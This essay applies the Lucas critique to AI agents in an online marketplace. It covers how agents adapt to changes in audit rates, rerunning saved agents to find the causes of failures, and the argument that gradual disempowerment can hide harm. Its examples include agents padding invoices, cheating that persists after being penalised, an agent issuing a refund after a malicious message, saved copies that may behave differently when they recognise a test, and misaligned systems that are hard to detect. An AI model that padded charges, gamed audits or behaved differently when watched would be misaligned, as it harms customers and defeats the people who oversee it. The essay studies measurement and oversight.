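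Changing the instructions given to simulated traders that run on language models can change how they behave. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that such traders expect recent price trends to continue, as many human investors do. Prompts designed to correct this habit weakened it and made bubbles significantly smaller. The study leaves open whether agents that learn from each other would lose the habit or strengthen it, so the long-run effect of the prompts could differ from the measured effect.

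Different kinds of AI agent may also respond differently to the same rule. Researchers who compared language models with trial-and-error learners told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that the two would probably react differently to swing pricing, in which an investment fund adjusts its price so that departing investors bear the cost of leaving. The researchers expected this difference but had not shown it. Still, it suggests that adaptation speeds measured on one kind of agent may not apply to another.

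### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful missing measurement is how long an estimated relationship stays accurate after a rule change is announced to agents in ordinary use. The marketplace could measure this by randomly dividing its sellers into three groups. It would announce a lower audit rate to the first group, make the same change for the second without announcing it, and leave the third group's rate unchanged. The result would be the number of days until the old estimate's error in the first group exceeds what the analyst can tolerate. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the announcement adds to the effect of experiencing the change, and the third would show what would have happened without the change.

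If the marketplace later restored the old rate, it could check whether padding returned to its old level. The cheating experiments suggest that it might not. The marketplace should also put all sellers who use the same operator in the same group, since their agents could otherwise pass news of the rate change between groups.

To separate the channels, the marketplace could save a copy of each agent before the change and give the same invoices to several versions a month later. Suppose the results were as follows:

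| Version of the agent | Padding |
|---|---|
| Saved copy, without the announcement | 2% |
| Saved copy, with the announcement | 6% |
| Saved copy, with the announcement and a month of stored memory | 7% |
| Agent now in use | 10% |

Context would account for 4 points, memory for 1, and retraining or replacement for the remaining 3. The split could depend on the order of the steps, as it did with the rule and the example. The marketplace could check for imitation by hiding other sellers' behaviour from some agents and seeing whether they still adapt as much. It could check for fixed differences by running several models under the same unchanged rule. Because saved copies might recognise that they are being tested, it should also compare the last version's padding in the test with the same agent's padding on real invoices.

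The analyst also needs enough data before the agents adapt again. Aldridge calculates how many observations it takes to tell whether trend-followers or their opponents dominate a market. If these traders' influence on each return is a tenth as large as that of ordinary news, counting how often prices keep moving in the same direction gives the right answer 95% of the time after about 2,700 observations. In a market that never closes, that takes about 112 days with hourly prices and more than seven years with daily ones. Volatility and trading volume can't be used to tell which group dominates, because they are the same in both cases. If traders change their behaviour every few weeks, 112 days of hourly data will mix several regimes.

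Fast adaptation can be better for the analyst than slow adaptation. Suppose the marketplace changes its audit rate once a year. If agents finish adapting in two days, the old estimate fails almost immediately, but the analyst gets 363 days of data on how agents behave once they have settled. If agents close only 1% of the remaining gap each day, the old estimate lasts longer, but they take 229 days to complete nine tenths of the change. Most of that year's data come from the transition and don't show settled behavior under either audit rate.

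## Which claims about cause past data can still support

Lucas wrote about predicting the effects of new rules, but people who investigate an AI agent often ask about something that has already happened, such as whether the agent was to blame for last month's overcharging. Lucas's argument is still relevant to these questions, because any claim about cause involves an alternative history, in which the other agents might have chosen different decision rules.

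Suppose ten sellers of equal size use the marketplace, the auditor checks 20% of invoices, and every seller's agent pads by 2%. Seller A then installs a new agent that acts as if each point of padding brought in $14 instead of $10. It pads by 6%, so average padding rises to 2.4%. The marketplace's target is 2%, so it announces that the auditor will check 21% of invoices. A's agent cuts its padding to 5.6%, the other nine cut theirs to 1.6%, and the average returns to 2%.

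How much difference the new agent makes to average padding depends on which of three questions the analyst is asking:

| Question | Answer | Data needed | Does Lucas's argument block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent's padding change, with everyone else's decision rules fixed? | It added 0.4 points | Logs, plus an experiment or a rerun of the agent | No |
| What would have happened if A had never installed it and everyone had adapted to its absence? | The same average | Records from a world without the agent, or from several regimes, or a model of how agents choose | Yes, if all the data come from one regime and the estimate leaves out how agents choose |
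| What will happen if A removes it now? | No change, or a fall of 0.4 points if the auditor keeps checking 21% | The same, plus evidence on how agents and overseers respond to a removal | Yes, except for changes of a kind that agents already expect |

### With everyone else's decision rules fixed

Lucas's argument concerns changes in agents' decision rules, so it doesn't block claims about post-policy effects, which are the effects of a change made after those rules are fixed. Logs from a single regime may be enough to support such claims. For example, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses records of a search engine's past ad auctions to estimate how the system would have performed with different thresholds for showing ads in the most prominent positions, "without incurring a reaction from the users or the advertisers".

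Agents with fixed decision rules can still behave differently when their circumstances change. If a buyer's agent always rejects prices above $100, a seller who raises the price to $110 loses the sale even though the buyer's rule hasn't changed. The analyst therefore has to know how the existing rules respond to situations that may never have come up.

A claim about a single event needs more information than a claim about an average. Suppose a buyer's agent accepts 60% of offers at $90 and 50% of offers at $100, and last Tuesday it rejected an offer of $90. If it makes a random choice each time, there is a 50% chance that it would have accepted $100 instead. But if it draws a random spending limit each morning, Tuesday's limit was below $90, so it would certainly have refused $100. With one offer a day, both mechanisms produce the same records. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely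 many mechanisms can fit the same probabilities, and that the answer to a counterfactual question may depend on which one the agent uses. If the analyst has no further information, they propose treating an agent's random choices in different situations as independent, which gives 50% here.

### Rerunning a saved agent

If the agent is software, an investigator may be able to restore it as it was on Tuesday and offer it $100, which is impossible with a household or a human trader.

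Investigators often read the transcript and judge what went wrong, or have a language model do so. According to Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, the best such method finds the decisive step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. Shah instead keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, has the same agent decide again from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. Rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also changes the result, because the agent makes all its later decisions again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a difference. If an agent falls for a malicious message and issues a refund, this method identifies the decision to refund, not the step that carried it out. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

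An agent that fails once may succeed on a second try even if the investigator changes nothing. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo. They restored 62 failed runs of office tasks, replaced one action in each with a correction suggested by another model, and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they let it continue five times from the same point with its original action. Corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points relative to the placebo, but no model could correct five of the failures. Canale and Soulis caution that the action worth correcting may not be the earliest cause of the failure.

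A restored agent may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved its environment at 24 points and ran five restored copies from each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the current position in the random number sequence. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The program's final score was the same throughout, so checking only the score would have missed the problem. Exact reruns may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, where the same input can produce different outputs, so investigators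 then have to compare averages over many reruns.

The result also depends on where the agent restarts. If an agent's mistake damaged a database, deleting the mistake from the agent's notes and continuing with the damaged database measures only the effect of remembering the mistake. To measure the whole effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would restart from before the mistake. They cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a clean copy of the program, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier repairs.

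These reruns don't reproduce how other agents would have adapted. In Canale and Soulis's simulated office, customers and warehouses are entries in a file. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) replays negotiations against recorded opponents who repeat their old offers, make a few small concessions once those offers run out, and never walk away. A tougher version of the negotiating agent therefore can't lose a deal through a walkout, so its results may look better than they would be against live opponents.

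The marketplace could rerun seller A's old agent in the same way. If the old agent is told that the auditor checks 21% of invoices, it pads by 1.6%. Average padding in the records would then have been 1.6% instead of 2%, so the analyst concludes that the new agent added 0.4 points. This is correct if the decision rules are fixed. But if A had kept its old agent, the marketplace would have had no reason to check more than 20% of invoices, and all ten sellers would have padded by 2%.

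Saving every seller's agent would help, because the marketplace could then rerun the whole population and let it adapt. But people made some of the decisions that mattered, such as when to raise the audit rate or buy a new agent, and the saved models don't include those people.

### If the agent had never existed

In 1984 the economist Herschel Grossman distinguished counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened under a different policy, from forecasts of what will happen. Lucas's main examples are about the future. Claims about the past are easier in some respects, because the analyst already knows which shocks occurred, which rules were in force and what agents did, while a forecaster has to predict all of these. But Lucas's argument still applies if the records come from a world where everyone had adapted to an agent and the claim is about a world where they hadn't.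 Mistakes in counterfactuals are also harder to discover than mistakes in forecasts, because a forecast can eventually be compared with what happened, while nobody can observe how last year would have gone without the agent.

The data needed to assess a recent deployment may already exist. Average padding was 2% before seller A installed its new agent, when everyone had adapted to the agent's absence, and it is 2% now. If nothing else has changed, the analyst can conclude that the agent has had no effect on the average.

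Older baselines are less reliable. Suppose records from before the marketplace had an auditor show padding of 10%, and all the sellers have since switched, for unrelated reasons, to agents that act on a gain of $14 a point. An analyst who uses the old figure will underestimate the auditor's effect by 4 points. A similar marketplace that never had an auditor could supply a more recent baseline, but only if its sellers use the same kinds of agents.

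Without a usable baseline, the analyst needs either data from several regimes or a structural model. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) describes the assumptions, sometimes unstated, that analysts make when they use such a model to estimate how bidders would have behaved under different auction rules. One is that the recorded behaviour was an equilibrium. Logs of agents that were still learning violate this assumption, so the paper looks for predictions that are robust to such violations.

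The effects of small changes are easier to estimate. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* borrows a method from physics, in which the operator changes a setting so slowly that everyone has always adapted to it. It uses data from a settled system to estimate how a tiny change would have affected performance if users and advertisers had finished adapting before the records began. The marketplace could use this approach to estimate the effect of checking 20.1% of invoices instead of 20%. Extrapolating from that estimate to a marketplace with no auditor would be risky.

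### If someone changes it now

Removing an agent doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If seller A goes back to its old agent and the auditor goes back to checking 20% of invoices, average padding stays at 2%. If the auditor keeps checking 21%, the average falls to 1.6%. Habits can also persist. In the cheating experiments, most agents still copied a cheat that an audit had penalised. So an agent that introduces a cheat could be responsible for most of the cheating that follows, yet removing it later might achieve little.

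Finding the cause of a past failure and preventing the next one also require different abilities. Canale and Soulis had models supervise the same agents step by step, without any indication of whether a run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models at repairing failures afterwards, was the weakest of the five live supervisors they tested.

Past data can still guide decisions that resemble earlier ones. In *Practical Policy Evaluation*, Kocherlakota considers a policymaker who makes one in a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point. Even if the public looks ahead, as in Lucas's examples, the policymaker can, under fairly weak conditions, use regressions on past data to find the best response to the current situation. Such a decision doesn't require the public to adapt to a new regime. If the marketplace often changes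 its audit rate by a point or two, its records may be enough to guide the next such change, but not a decision to abolish audits.

Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon raised a related objection to Lucas in the early 1980s. In Lucas's main examples, the government permanently changes its rule, though people had until then behaved as if it never could. Leeper and Zha explain that this is inconsistent because the government does something the public considered impossible. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon argued that analysts should treat anything that changes unpredictably as random, including the rule itself. People would then assign probabilities to the possible rules and choose their own decision rules accordingly.

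This makes past data more useful in one way, since a history with several rule changes shows how people behave when they know the rules can change. But it also means the policymaker is part of the system. An analyst can specify what the auditor does in a counterfactual, but has to predict it in a forecast, and the auditor may respond to the sellers, as it did when A's agent began to pad more.

Sellers can also anticipate the marketplace's decisions. Suppose the auditor still checks 20% of invoices, but sellers think there is a one in ten chance that the marketplace has secretly suspended audits. They expect an audit rate of 18% and pad by 2.8%. An analyst who assumes they expect 20% will infer that each point of padding brings in $10.80 and predict padding of 10.8% without audits, but the correct figure is 10%. In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy (2019) study this kind of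 error in structural models. It arises because real agents know that policy may change and that the modellers' estimates will guide the change, while the agents in the model consider such a change impossible. Depending on the technology, the resulting estimate can be too low, too high or have the wrong sign.

### When a harmful agent seems to change nothing

Seller A's new agent has no effect on average padding once everyone has adapted, because the auditor responds by checking 5% more invoices. The agent still does harm, since A's customers pay 5.6% too much instead of 2% and the auditor has more work. Customers of the other nine sellers pay slightly less than before.

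Now suppose the other sellers install the same agent one by one, and the auditor has enough computing capacity to check at most 25% of invoices:

| Sellers with the new agent | Share of invoices checked | Average padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 21% | 2% |
| 5 | 25% | 2% |
| 6 | 25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 25% | 4% |

The first five agents leave the average unchanged, and each of the last five raises it by 0.4 points. An analyst who attributes the increase by timing would blame the sixth seller but not the first, although their agents are identical.

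Removing agents one at a time gives misleading results too. When all ten sellers have the new agent, removing any one of them lowers the average by 0.4 points, and these ten effects add up to 4 points, twice the actual rise. When only one seller has the agent, removing it changes nothing. Shah describes the same problem for two steps that cause a failure only together. Each looks fully responsible if the other stays bad, but neither seems to matter if the agent decides the other again. Shah's solution is the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In the marketplace, it assigns each agent 0.2 points, which adds up to the actual rise of 2 points. But calculating it requires knowing the settled average for every number of new agents from zero to ten. If only three sellers have switched, past data cover just four of those eleven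 cases.

A harmful agent's measured effect can also be small because another harmful agent would have taken its place. Suppose the marketplace recommends one seller for each product, and the recommended seller's agent pads every $1,000 invoice by $100. Removing that agent would save customers only $10 per invoice, because the recommendation would go to a rival whose agent pads by $90. Removing only the rival's agent would save them nothing, because the rival isn't making any sales. Removing both would save $100 per invoice if the next seller in line is honest.

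Whether past data reveal this depends on how the replacement would happen. If the rival already competes for every order, the marketplace can look at days when the first seller was out of stock. If the rival would have built its agent only after seeing a gap in the market, the data contain no record of that agent.

The $10 is the right figure for a marketplace deciding whether to ban only the first agent, but it is a poor measure of whether that agent behaves badly. To judge the agent's behavior, the marketplace can compare its invoices with honest ones for the same orders. The difference is $100 per invoice, and no rival can affect it because the sale has already taken place.

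### Noticing misaligned systems

A search for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers or users didn't intend, can miss some of them if it starts with those that have made overall results worse. In the marketplace, it would miss the first five sellers' agents and most of the damage done by the recommended seller's agent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how replacement could hide harm on a much larger scale. They argue that competition will push companies and governments to hand over work and decisions to AI, and that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't. If so, one company's decision to keep people in charge would have little measurable effect on people's overall influence, even if the combined effect of all such decisions were very large. The argument is theoretical, and they don't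 measure how often such replacement occurs. It also depends on AI being more competitive than people in nearly every role.

They add that society could drift away from what people want while every AI system does exactly what its operator specified, so checking each system against its own instructions wouldn't reveal the drift. If Seller A told its agent to favour revenue, for example, the agent is working as intended even though customers overpay.

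Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden onto the institution doing the correcting and leave it more vulnerable. The auditor is in this position, because the share of invoices it has to check rises with every seller that switches, while average padding stays at 2% until five have switched. The marketplace would therefore get an earlier warning from the auditor's workload than from average padding, which the auditor is there to control.

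To find the total effect of the new agents, the marketplace would have to remove them as a group and give everyone time to adapt. If all ten were in use, removing them would lower average padding from 4% to 2% and free a fifth of the auditor's capacity. This test becomes harder as more of an economy depends on the agents. Kulveit and colleagues note that for many of the systems they worry about, researchers lack an external reference point for measuring alignment. The marketplace could create one by reserving some product categories for sellers who write their own invoices. But if the same auditor covers both groups, raising its checking rate would also change how the human sellers behave.
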